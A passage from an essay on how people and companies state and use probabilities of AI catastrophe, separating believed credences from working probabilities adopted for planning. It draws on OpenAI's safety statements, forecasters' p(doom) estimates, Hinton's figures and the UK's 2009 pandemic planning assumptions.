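In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner go further with a similarly low figure. They represent the estimate of Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, by entering 1% for two of the probabilities in their model, and find that society should still be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. They infer that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation supposes that the payments make a good outcome certain, so the inference also needs the assumption that actual spending would do some good. Someone who would pay a tenth of her income for a perfect cure might pay nothing for a drug that doesn't work, and a third of Jones's simulations end in no spending partly because the spending would be ineffective.

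People often quote results like these without their assumptions. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) gives Jones's conclusion as between 1 and 8% of GDP a year, or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, in a sentence that omits the assumed risk and the simulations in which the best amount was zero. The dollar figures are also inconsistent, since 8% of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion if 1% is $290 billion. An analyst can make such omissions less likely by putting the assumption in the same sentence as the result, as in "if the risk is 1% and spending works moderately well, then about 16%".

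Some critics would rather keep such figures out of policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments have to prioritise, and that they also don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. This objection is strong against an analysis that needs an accurate probability. It is much weaker against Aarne and Petrie, whose result hardly changes for probabilities between 1% and 10%, and it applies to Jones mainly below about 1%, where a small error can change whether any spending is justified.

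A more common failure may be to work on the probability when the answer depends on something else. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether mainframes, rather than laptops and games consoles, would supply it. Analysts of the treaty could similarly argue for months over whether the probability is 5% or 10% without asking what each government thinks winning is worth.

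### Companies

In a 2023 statement about its plans for artificial general intelligence, OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious. It said it would be delighted if they turned out to be right, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". This closely matches how philosophers describe acceptance, since the company promised to act on a claim whether or not it turned out to be true.

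OpenAI's promise to operate as if the risks were existential doesn't include a probability. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and somebody who puts it at 50% could both operate that way, but they would want very different budgets. We can only find out what the company accepted by looking at what the promise changed. OpenAI said that it would be more cautious than many users would like, and that it would significantly change its plans for releasing models if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. It didn't say how it would measure the harms and benefits or who would decide.

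The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine an oil company that publishes an admirable statement on climate change, promises to do everything environmentalists want once the threat becomes real, and keeps drilling until then. OpenAI had argued for releasing models gradually so that society could adapt. Alexander pointed out that this was an argument for releasing one model, waiting until people had adapted, then releasing the next. Instead, the company had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He also thought this kind of research left safety researchers less time. A public forecast for the arrival of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, which he suspected was an overreaction.

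This conduct doesn't prove that OpenAI had failed to accept the danger. Whether a company that accepts a serious risk should slow down depends on what it thinks that would achieve. Alexander sets out the best arguments he can think of for racing ahead. A careful company might need to build a lead now so that it can slow down and work on safety later, when the research matters most. Making the easy discoveries early might prevent a sudden jump in AI ability later, and an early, minor disaster might alert governments in time. Someone who believes all this could race whether their working probability of catastrophe was 10% or 50%.

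Alexander doesn't find OpenAI's argument convincing. Rivals had matched OpenAI's systems within months, so its lead didn't last. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to study. The plan also required companies to start behaving well just when they would be most tempted not to. His disagreement with OpenAI is therefore mostly about strategy, and a more precise probability wouldn't resolve it.

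Alexander did ask for something that would help, "firmer trigger-action plans". OpenAI's charter already promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Alexander asked who would decide whether the chance was better than even, what would count as artificial general intelligence, and which rivals would qualify. A company that wants to keep competing could easily estimate the chance at 45%, which would not meet that trigger.

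By November 2025 OpenAI had changed its wording. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "we treat the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic". The new sentence covers only superintelligent systems, whereas the old one covered artificial general intelligence and whatever followed it. Accepting it also requires less, because almost anyone who thinks a catastrophe is possible already believes that the risks are potentially catastrophic. The document adds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that AI at around today's level should face minimal additional regulation. The statement about control is a real commitment, but it will bind the company only when somebody decides that a system is superintelligent.

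OpenAI's more precise commitments are about what its models can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology, for example, a model counts as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offer. OpenAI won't release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. "Critical" models need safeguards during development.

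Companies have sometimes applied these rules to a model without establishing that it had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, the third of its AI Safety Levels, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model needed them, but could no longer rule this out. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in that way. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

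These precautionary designations are good examples of acceptance, because the company treats "this model is High" as given when deciding on release and security, while leaving open whether it is true. But the company is accepting a claim about capability, and accepting it fully rather than to some degree, so the designation doesn't imply any particular probability of a catastrophe, or even of a severe attack. A capable model causes harm only if somebody misuses it or it misbehaves, and the safeguards are meant to prevent both. Because the company left open whether the model was High, the designation shouldn't be cited later as its finding that the model was that dangerous.

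Designating a capability suits a company better than choosing a probability of extinction. Testers can measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, and the result affects what engineers do next. But the framework covers only the dangers it lists, and a company could follow it perfectly while contributing to a race that the company itself thinks has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

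The framework also specifies what would reopen a decision more clearly than the 2023 statement does. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model, and it promises to reassess its tests as these methods improve. It will also review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. A further clause lets it relax them if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. A rival's release isn't evidence of what OpenAI's model can do, so this is a practical reason for changing the company's requirements. To limit the damage, the clause requires OpenAI to confirm the release rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

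### Can a company accept what its employees disbelieve?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends how the company should treat each model. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Engineers then have to build the safeguards decided on, though some of them may think the model is harmless. It's not obvious what would count as the company's view in such a case.

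The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to believing it as a body, even if few of them believe it individually. A reading group may settle on an interpretation of a poem that most of its members privately doubt. K. Brad Wray objected that this is acceptance rather than belief, because the members adopt the view to serve the group's goals. Raul Hakli also concluded that the views of groups must be acceptances, because groups can choose their views but nobody can choose a belief. Gilbert has defended calling them beliefs.

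The dispute hardly matters for a working probability, because on all three accounts a company can adopt a figure that none of its employees believes. The charity trustees did this when they settled on 7.7%. It is harder to say when doing so is reasonable. If five directors all have credences below 3%, each will think that planning on 10% wastes money, so they need an outside reason, such as an insurer who requires it. If their credences run from 1% to 20%, then 10% is a compromise they can all defend. This extends Lennertz's rule about ranges from one person to several, and the rule seems about as reliable for groups.

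Gilbert's account fits a committee better than a large company. Most of the engineers never made a joint commitment and work for people who have the authority to decide. That may be enough to bind them in their jobs, but it doesn't oblige them to say they agree.

Anthropic's employees appear to believe more than the company has accepted. Evan Hubinger introduced his estimate of more than 10% by writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that the estimate is his own and that Anthropic hasn't officially assigned one. His "we" could mean that many people at the company each believe this, or that the company does. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees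 are generally more concerned. Anthropic responded by stressing the strength of its safeguards.

We can't infer from these posts that Anthropic plans on a 10% risk, or that it should. Employees' credences are evidence about the danger, and a company would be foolish to ignore them. But a board has to decide what to accept for each purpose, and it might reasonably use one figure for its security budget and none for setting salaries. If most senior employees put the risk above 10% and the company planned everything as though it were zero, those employees could fairly ask why.

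A group can also state an assumption without having plans of its own. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reports on an open letter that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, signed in September 2026. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the time of the report. The signatories wrote that "we must assume there is a significant chance" of AI systems soon becoming superhuman at mathematics, and that the systems' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons would probably grow as quickly. A mathematician can sign the letter without committing any money. If the Royal Society declared an emergency, as the signatories want, its officers would have to decide what it should do differently.

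An organisation's figure is also more likely than a person's to go out of date unnoticed. When a researcher with a credence of 10% learns something important, her credence will usually move even without a scheduled review. If a company plans on a figure that nobody there believes, new evidence may change every employee's mind and leave the figure as it was. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about how the company is applying it and ask for a summary of a model's test results, which helps people who already suspect a mistake. A company that uses a working probability should also make one person responsible for reviewing it, set a date for the next review, and list the events that would bring that review forward.

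## Keeping a working probability from becoming a belief

A company's working probability can go out of date because nobody there believes it, but someone who uses her own figure for years may come to believe it. The regulator who had to hire inspection teams put the risk at 1 to 20%, and planned on 18.1% because a missing team would cost her nine times as much as a spare one. Suppose that after three years of budgets she has come to think 18% is about right, and now puts the risk at 9 to 27%. If every figure in that range is equally likely, the same rule about unequal costs gives her a new working probability of 25.2%. Her figure has risen without any new evidence, because she came to believe a number that already allowed for the unequal costs and then allowed for them again.

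### Holding a belief back

When a person accepts something, she must hold back the usual effects of what she believes, which Soter calls gating. To do this, she has to notice each time the belief is about to influence her. Someone who expects a friend to be late for lunch, but accepts that he will be punctual, makes no other plans and tries not to think about the last three times he was late. A parent who accepts, in general, that his child is telling the truth has a much harder job, because his doubts could affect almost anything he does with the child. Soter therefore thinks of acceptance as a long series of small efforts rather than a single decision, and people can be more or less successful at it.

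Someone who sets aside a belief can also choose what to reason from instead. If she believes that Joe stole the money, she can reason as she did before she saw the evidence against him, treat the question as open, or reason as if Amy did it. Soter says that people can gate uncertainty as well as confident belief. This matters for the manager with the security budget, who is setting aside a vague credence of 1 to 20% and reasoning from 10%.

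The evidence for gating comes from research on emotions. Psychologists distinguish between preventing an emotion, for instance by avoiding a situation or seeing it differently, and controlling its effects once it has started, for instance by keeping a straight face at something disgusting. Soter thinks acceptance resembles the second kind of control, because it leaves a belief in place and blocks its usual effects. Studies she cites found that controlling an emotion's effects takes effort and makes people worse at other demanding tasks. People who rely on it in daily life also tend to feel worse, and researchers generally consider it a poor long-term strategy.

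Soter argues that people can block the effects of emotions, and that beliefs have similar effects, so people can probably block those too. She reports no experiments on people accepting something they didn't believe. The analogy makes gating plausible, but it doesn't establish that blocking a belief works the same way as blocking an emotion or has the same drawbacks. It is weakest for reasoning, since psychologists have studied how people hide emotions much more than how they keep emotions out of their thinking. Researchers could test gating more directly by asking people to plan with a figure they disbelieve while remembering a string of digits, then checking whether their plans move back towards their own credences.

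If Soter is right, people who are tired or busy will tend to fall back on what they believe. The risk is fairly low for an analyst, because his spreadsheet multiplies by 0.1 however tired he is. It is higher for the manager when she decides between meetings whether an engineer's warning can wait until Monday, because she has to remember to apply her 10% herself. She could decide in advance which kinds of warning need an answer the same day.

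Soter also thinks that accepting something for a long time may unintentionally change a person's beliefs, because it changes what she pays attention to and so what evidence she finds. The graduate who takes a safety job on a working probability of 10% will spend years reading safety research and having lunch with worried colleagues. If her credence rises, that may be because she has learned things she would have missed in the ordinary job. She should be able to name the results or arguments that changed her mind, and say whether she looked as hard for opposing ones. If she can't name any, she may just have got used to the 10% figure.

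### Arguing for a side

People who have to argue for a position tend to become more convinced of it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested this with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021, two in person and two online. The organisers assigned sides at random, so any systematic difference in opinion between the sides had to come from the assignment. Debaters learned the motion, prepared for 15 minutes without doing research, answered a survey, debated for an hour, and answered a second survey.

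The surveys asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize. The surveys also asked how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. This measured how strong debaters thought the case was, without asking how well they would argue it.

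Before the debaters knew the motions, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the proposing side rated facts that suited it 7.2 percentage points more likely than their opponents did, and rated their side 5.9 points more likely to win other debates. After the debate, the gaps were about 5 and 8 points. There was no clear effect before the debate on how debaters divided money between charities. At the online events, increasing the prize from €5 to €50 didn't reduce the gap in factual beliefs. That gap was smaller among more experienced debaters, but the gap in confidence in their side was not.

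These effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 21% as large as the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Each gap is also the difference between two sides pushed in opposite directions. At the online events, the average answers of judges, who had no side to defend, fell between those of the two sides. A typical debater's factual beliefs may therefore have moved by about half of the 7.2 points.

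The debaters' answers were mostly near 50%, so we can't add the 3.6-point shift directly to a small probability. An equal shift in log-odds would move a credence of 10% to 11.4% and one of 2% to 2.3%, which would hardly matter. But the last survey came straight after the debate, so we don't know whether the effect would fade within days or grow over years of making the same case. The debaters' situation is closer to that of a campaigner who defends 10% to ministers every week than to that of an analyst who enters 10% into a model and isn't trying to convince anyone. The campaigner may also be better at her job if she believes the figure, since debaters whose opinions happened to fit their assigned side scored higher.

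The experiment casts doubt on hearing the other side as a remedy. After an hour of listening to their opponents, debaters could list more arguments for the other side, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only slightly and the gap in confidence didn't narrow at all. An organisation that invites a sceptic to its annual review may learn something, but it shouldn't assume that the staff who defend its figure will become neutral. It would do better to ask for estimates from people who have never had to defend the figure, as the researchers did with the judges.

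A number can influence people even when nobody argues for it. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions, about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, with 36 groups of participants and found large effects.

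These people saw a number once and answered within minutes. A planner sees her working probability for years, so it could influence her more, but she also has her own opinions and time to think about them. It seems she shouldn't begin a review by asking whether the risk is higher or lower than 10%, but should write down what she thinks the risk is before she looks at the figure she has been using.

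### A credence that doesn't feel true

Some people have the reverse problem. They state a probability and could defend it, but don't feel that it is true. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written shortly after the release of GPT-4, the philosopher Carlsmith describes having been one of them. He found the arguments strong enough to take seriously and went to work on the problem, but when he looked at farmland from a bus he couldn't imagine it covered in computers. Many of his colleagues were also convinced by the arguments but still expected, at a gut level, that life would go on as normal.

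He used to think this was a reason to be more sceptical in his considered judgement. He now gives his gut less weight, because it has reacted strongly to things he already expected. In 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters who organised a Valentine's Day party in a small simulated town. Afterwards, the idea that we live in a simulation felt more plausible to him. But a friend had told him months earlier that experiments like this were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so the paper should have changed his view very little. Similarly, the trenches can still shock recruits who have been told about them, and most people take their own death more seriously after a doctor has given them a date.

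In these cases, people were slow to believe something true at a gut level. But people have also predicted many disasters that never happened, and those who calmly ignored the predictions were right. Carlsmith accepts that the gut can be an important signal and that people should be wary of anyone who tells them to ignore it. Still, a lack of fear is weak evidence when the danger is unlike anything a person has experienced.

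Someone who says 10% but feels nothing might have accepted the figure without believing it. But Carlsmith's estimate responded to arguments, so it was a credence even though he didn't feel it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a less clear case. The writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, used to give a p(doom) of 5 to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", without believing there was much chance of the more extreme outcomes. The writer now blames a lack of technical understanding and a wish for an emotionally tolerable position. A figure chosen for comfort is a poor credence, and also a poor working probability because it wasn't chosen to help with any decision.

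### What a credence can't be expected to do

Carlsmith offers a rule for people who suspect that their credences lag behind what they know. They should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold, because a credence should equal the average of the credences a person might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone's credence in AI catastrophe is 10% and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be 20% by next year. Even if it would otherwise fall to zero, the average is 12%, so her credence should be at least 12% now.

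The rule limits how much an expected event should raise someone's credence. If a planner is 90% sure that next year's AI systems will be able to run a small business, seeing them do it should multiply her credence in catastrophe by at most 1/0.9, which would raise it from 10% to about 11%. If she thinks seeing this would frighten her into saying 30%, she should consider why she isn't more worried now.

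Small increases can still be predictable. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build AGI by 2040, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do. If catastrophe can't happen without AGI, her credence is 4%. She should expect it to rise to 5% when AGI arrives, and then probably fall as the danger passes. Carlsmith thinks this is why some reasonable people who aren't very worried should expect to become more worried for a while. But an increase that she thinks is 80% likely can't raise her credence by more than a quarter of its current value.

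The rule doesn't require anyone to stand by an old figure. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should admit the mistake and change the estimate. The rule also assumes that people will respond sensibly to evidence, so it doesn't apply to someone who expects to be brainwashed.

People who expect new evidence to raise their credence should raise it now, but a working probability can be due to rise for other reasons. A charity whose trustees plan on 7.7% may have agreed to switch to 20% in January, when they will join a partnership that uses 20% for all its grants. The trustees can be certain that the figure will rise, and they have no reason to raise it now. A planned increase is suspicious only if the reason for it is expected evidence. If a manager intends to use 10% this year and 20% once she has seen how dangerous the next generation of models is, she already expects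 to be convinced, and she should ask whether her credence is too low.

### Keeping two records

The simplest protection is to write down the credence and the working probability separately and date each one. The manager's record for an AI catastrophe before 2050 might look like this.

| Date | Credence | Working probability, for the security budget | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1 to 20% | 10% | The safeguards are worth buying at 20% but not at 1%, so she needs one figure |
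| March 2027 | 2 to 33% | 10% | A test result twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming |
| October 2027 | 2 to 33% | 5% | At the yearly review, the board asks every department to plan on 5% |

She updates her credence whenever she finds relevant evidence, but she updates the working probability only at reviews, which some evidence can trigger early. If she had kept only one number, the board's request in October 2027 would have looked like good news about AI.

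She should write down her first credence before she starts using the working probability, because she may not be able to recover an uninfluenced opinion afterwards. At each review she should write a new credence before reading the old entries, then compare them and give a reason for any difference. If her range has moved towards her working probability and the only reason she can find is that everyone at work uses it, she should return to the earlier range. She should also check that she isn't counting her own figure as new evidence. A consultant's report that puts the risk at 10% shouldn't affect her credence if the consultant got the number from her last budget.

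Writing down "1 to 20%" doesn't guarantee that she believes it. She can check by recording a few things she expects to see before the next review and how likely she thinks each one is. If they happen and she is badly shaken, Carlsmith's rule suggests that she never fully believed the probability she wrote down.

### A forecaster who changed his adjustment

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published enough of his reasoning to test this procedure on. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), he assigned probabilities to most of eleven claims that contradict the case for AI doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon. His probability of doom from these arguments alone, which he later called his "inside view", was 30.63%. He then multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and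 by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. Together, these factors multiply the figure by 0.09, giving 2.76%. Within two weeks, he became more doubtful that AI would be aligned by default, and his inside view rose to about 37.5% and his adjusted figure to 3.38%.

In August 2026 he revised both. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives an inside view of 42.22%. He dropped the first and third adjustments and replaced the second with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own figure. The result is 17.42%, as he says. (The 0.88% is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the event in his own model.)

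He attributes most of the increase to the new adjustment rather than to new evidence about the danger. Applying each year's adjustment to each year's inside view confirms this.

| Inside view | With the 2025 adjustment | With the 2026 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (2025) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 42.22% (2026) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

If he had kept the old adjustment, a year of AI news would have moved his estimate by less than half a percentage point. Anyone who saw only the headline figures would have thought the year's events had made him five times as worried.

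We can make this comparison because he wrote down the parts as well as the total, but doing so didn't stop him from making the mistake or help him find it quickly. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a 2025 interview, Shapira had already objected that people in a world about to be destroyed would also notice that humanity had never died out before. Robins agreed that he had misused this as evidence and changed the factor from 0.75 to 0.8. This and two other changes raised his total from 3% to 8%. The 2026 post starts from 3.38% and doesn't mention the 8%.

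His intuition may have influenced the calculation. Before he wrote the first post, he thought the answer was between 1 and 5%, and he warned readers to be suspicious that his result fell in the middle of that range. A commenter suspected that he might have picked other factors if his inside view had been different. When Shapira asked for his intuition without any mathematics, he said 3% and explained that he had already been thinking in terms of similar factors. After his calculation reached 8%, his gut feeling was about 5%, and he agreed that the discussion was in some sense a theoretical exercise for him. We can't tell from this whether his intuition determined which factors he chose or came from thinking about them.

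The two-number record needs some changes here, because neither of his figures is a working probability. The inside view is a step in the calculation, and the adjusted figure is his credence after taking other people's opinions into account. He didn't choose either for a particular decision. The closest he came to accepting something was the 60% weight, which he calls largely arbitrary and used because he wanted a headline number. A fuller record would list each step, mark any input adopted for convenience, and show whether each change came from evidence or from correcting a mistake. By Carlsmith's rule, someone whose probability is 3.38% should think there is at most a 19% chance that new evidence will ever raise it to 17.42%, but correcting a mistake in the adjustment doesn't break the rule.

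Robins told Shapira that he would support much the same policies at 1%, 5% or 15%, including stricter cybersecurity at AI companies, so his mistake made little difference to those policies. It would have mattered to someone choosing a career with the graduate's payoffs, because her threshold was 5%. She would have taken the ordinary job based on his 2025 figure and the safety job based on his 2026 figure.

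## Stating a working probability to other people

Anyone who borrowed Robins's probability could look up how he reached it. But most people hear a probability of AI catastrophe in a single sentence, and have to work out from a word or two whether the speaker believes the figure or is only using it.

### "Is", "think", "assume" and "plan on"

Philosophers disagree about when someone may flatly assert something. Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that people should assert only what they know, while others think a reasonable belief is enough. On either view, the manager whose credence runs from 1 to 20% shouldn't tell people that "the risk is 10%" just because she used 10% for her security budget. Her listeners may repeat the figure on her authority and can fairly ask for her evidence. She has some evidence for her range but none for 10% in particular.

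The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. "The risk is 10%, but I don't think it's 10%" is absurd in the same way, but "We're planning on 10%, but I don't think it's 10%" makes sense. If a speaker could add "but I don't believe that figure" without sounding confused, she has told people what she accepts rather than what she believes.

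| Wording | What the speaker commits herself to | A fair question to ask her |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is 10%" | The evidence supports 10%, and other people can rely on it | What is the evidence? |
| "I think the risk is 10%" | 10% is her credence, though others may disagree | What would change your mind? |
| "We assume a 10% risk" | Her group will reason from 10% in this analysis | Would the conclusion be different at 2%? |
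| "We plan on a 10% risk" | Her group will spend and act as if the risk were 10% | Why does 10% suit this decision? |

These phrases can still be misread. Someone who says "I assume you've eaten" is usually reporting a belief, and "plan on rain" can sound like a forecast. Saying what the assumption is for helps. The words "as if" made OpenAI's 2023 promise to "operate as if these risks are existential" fairly clear. But *Will AI kill everyone?* quotes it among warnings from AI experts, where a hurried reader could take it as the company's opinion.

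### Hinton's two figures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, posted a video of a question-and-answer session with Geoffrey Hinton in June 2024. About 38 minutes in, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He added that, taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, a plausible figure was about 10 to 20%.

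He may have meant that 10 to 20% was his credence. His own reasoning led him to more than 50%, but he may have lowered his estimate because other well-informed people disagreed. Forecasters sometimes call the original estimate an independent impression and the lowered one an all-things-considered view. Suppose his independent impression was 50% and the people he knew averaged 5%. He would reach 10% by giving his own opinion a ninth of the weight, and 20% by giving it a third. Either is a reasonable amount of deference for someone who thinks the people he knows are about as well informed as he is.

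Or he may have believed the risk was above 50% but accepted 10 to 20% when speaking in public, perhaps because he didn't want to sound extreme. In that case, anyone who reports the lower range as his estimate is mistaken.

One way to decide between these readings is to ask how he would vote in a secret ballot on halting the training of larger AI systems. If a halt were justified only at a risk above 30%, he would vote for it if he acted on 50% and against it if he acted on 10 to 20%. A figure he had adopted only for public use shouldn't affect his vote. The readings also differ on what would change the lower range. If he learned that most of his sceptical friends had never read the arguments, a credence that deferred to them should rise towards 50%, but a figure for public use could stay where it was as long as audiences found higher ones hard to take seriously.

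His later statements don't settle the matter. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported in December 2024 that he gave a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. He had already given that range in the METR session in June, so the odds had not shortened since then. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that he gave CNN the same range in August 2026 and said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A range that stays the same through two years of rapid progress looks a little more like a public position than a credence, but it is wide enough that his credence could have changed a good deal within it. His remark in the METR session seems to fit a sincere credence slightly better, because he called the lower range plausible and based it on other people's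 opinions, which are a kind of evidence.

Readers seldom see both figures. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* says that Hinton "has said there's a 10–20% chance" but doesn't mention that he was allowing for other people's views. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes only his "more than 50 percent". Both quotations are accurate, but someone who read only the second would think Hinton much more worried than someone who read only the first.

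Hinton was right to give both his own estimate and one adjusted for other people's opinions, because the adjusted figure is hard to combine with theirs. Suppose nine researchers put the risk at 5% and a tenth puts it at 50%. Their average is 9.5%. If the tenth defers to the average and publishes only 9.5%, anyone who then averages the ten published figures will get about 5.5%, which barely reflects the tenth researcher's own view.

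### A belief that people called a thought experiment

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, and said that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He named none of them, so outsiders can't check this. If it is true, some publicly stated probabilities are lower than the speakers' credences, as Hinton's may have been.

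Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally thought the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that present models pose a low risk and that his worry was superintelligence built by AI systems that improve themselves. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon likewise told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now.

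Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how millions of people reacted when they first encountered such numbers. It says that researchers who cite 10% among themselves may only mean that they are deeply uncertain about an unprecedented technology, but hardly anybody would tolerate a 10% risk from an aeroplane or a drug. It concludes that people outside the labs increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm "rather than a probabilistic thought experiment".

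The Axios article is right that researchers are used to talking in probabilities and most people aren't. But someone conducting a thought experiment only supposes something, whereas Hubinger said what he thought and introduced it with the words "earnestly believe". Another researcher may use 10% loosely, and Hubinger's evidence may be weak, but that is a reason to doubt his belief and doesn't make it a supposition. People who took his statement as a safety warning understood him correctly, and the article reports elsewhere that the figure was his view.

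Some readers suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. If they were right, the statement was insincere, but it still wasn't a thought experiment. The suspicion is weak in Coxon's case. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Hubinger still works there and may well have shares, but he also wrote that the company has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human wishes, which makes a marketing motive less likely.

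Retellings did change other parts of what the two men said. Scribner writes that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That omits the most important part of Hubinger's estimate, the 10%, since one in a billion is also a non-zero chance. The dates are also easy to confuse, because Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, around 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If the danger were spread evenly over those ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think it is spread evenly, but a reader who attached his 10% to Coxon's date would be claiming something neither of them wrote.

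### A planning figure that people took for a prediction

British officials had the opposite problem during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, a review of the response for the UK's four governments, Hine (2010) explains that planning assumptions describe the kinds and scale of challenge organisations should be ready for, and aren't necessarily predictions. On 16 July 2009 the government released a planning assumption of up to 65,000 deaths, which it called a reasonable worst case. Many headlines were alarmist, and people got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. The UK had counted 457 deaths by 18 March 2010.

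The low death toll doesn't show that 65,000 was a bad figure to plan on. Before the pandemic, national plans had included scenarios of 55,000, 210,000 to 315,000, and 750,000 deaths, and in May 2009 some areas weren't ready even for the lowest. By August every region of England and Wales had plans for managing 65,000 deaths. The planners used the figure as intended, and the confusion arose among people who weren't using it to plan.

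The government tried to prevent the confusion. Sir Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer for England, took great care to tell journalists that the figures weren't predictions. The journalists Hine interviewed had understood him, and some of them reported the figures responsibly. But the worst case was the only figure the public had for how the pandemic might develop, including how many people would die. Scientists produced forecasts, which became very accurate once they had data from the first wave, but the government never used them publicly.

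The wording made matters worse. Hine heard that people often took "planning assumptions" to mean likely events, and that "reasonable worst case" suggested something reasonably likely. Each input to the calculation was itself a reasonable worst case, so the combination was much less likely than any one of them. The analyst who used 80% for each of the five steps towards an AI catastrophe got a figure of 33%, which is too high for the same reason. He would mislead people if he called it reasonable.

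Hine warned that the gap between the official figure and the mild illness people saw around them could have damaged trust in the government, though she thought its communications had mostly worked well. She recommended that officials reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case" and set up a group to review how they calculate planning scenarios and use them in public. She also thought they should regularly publish their best estimates of spread and deaths, which seems the most useful suggestion for AI. A government that told its departments to plan on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe should also publish the probability it believes, because if it only says that 10% isn't a forecast, people have no other number to use.

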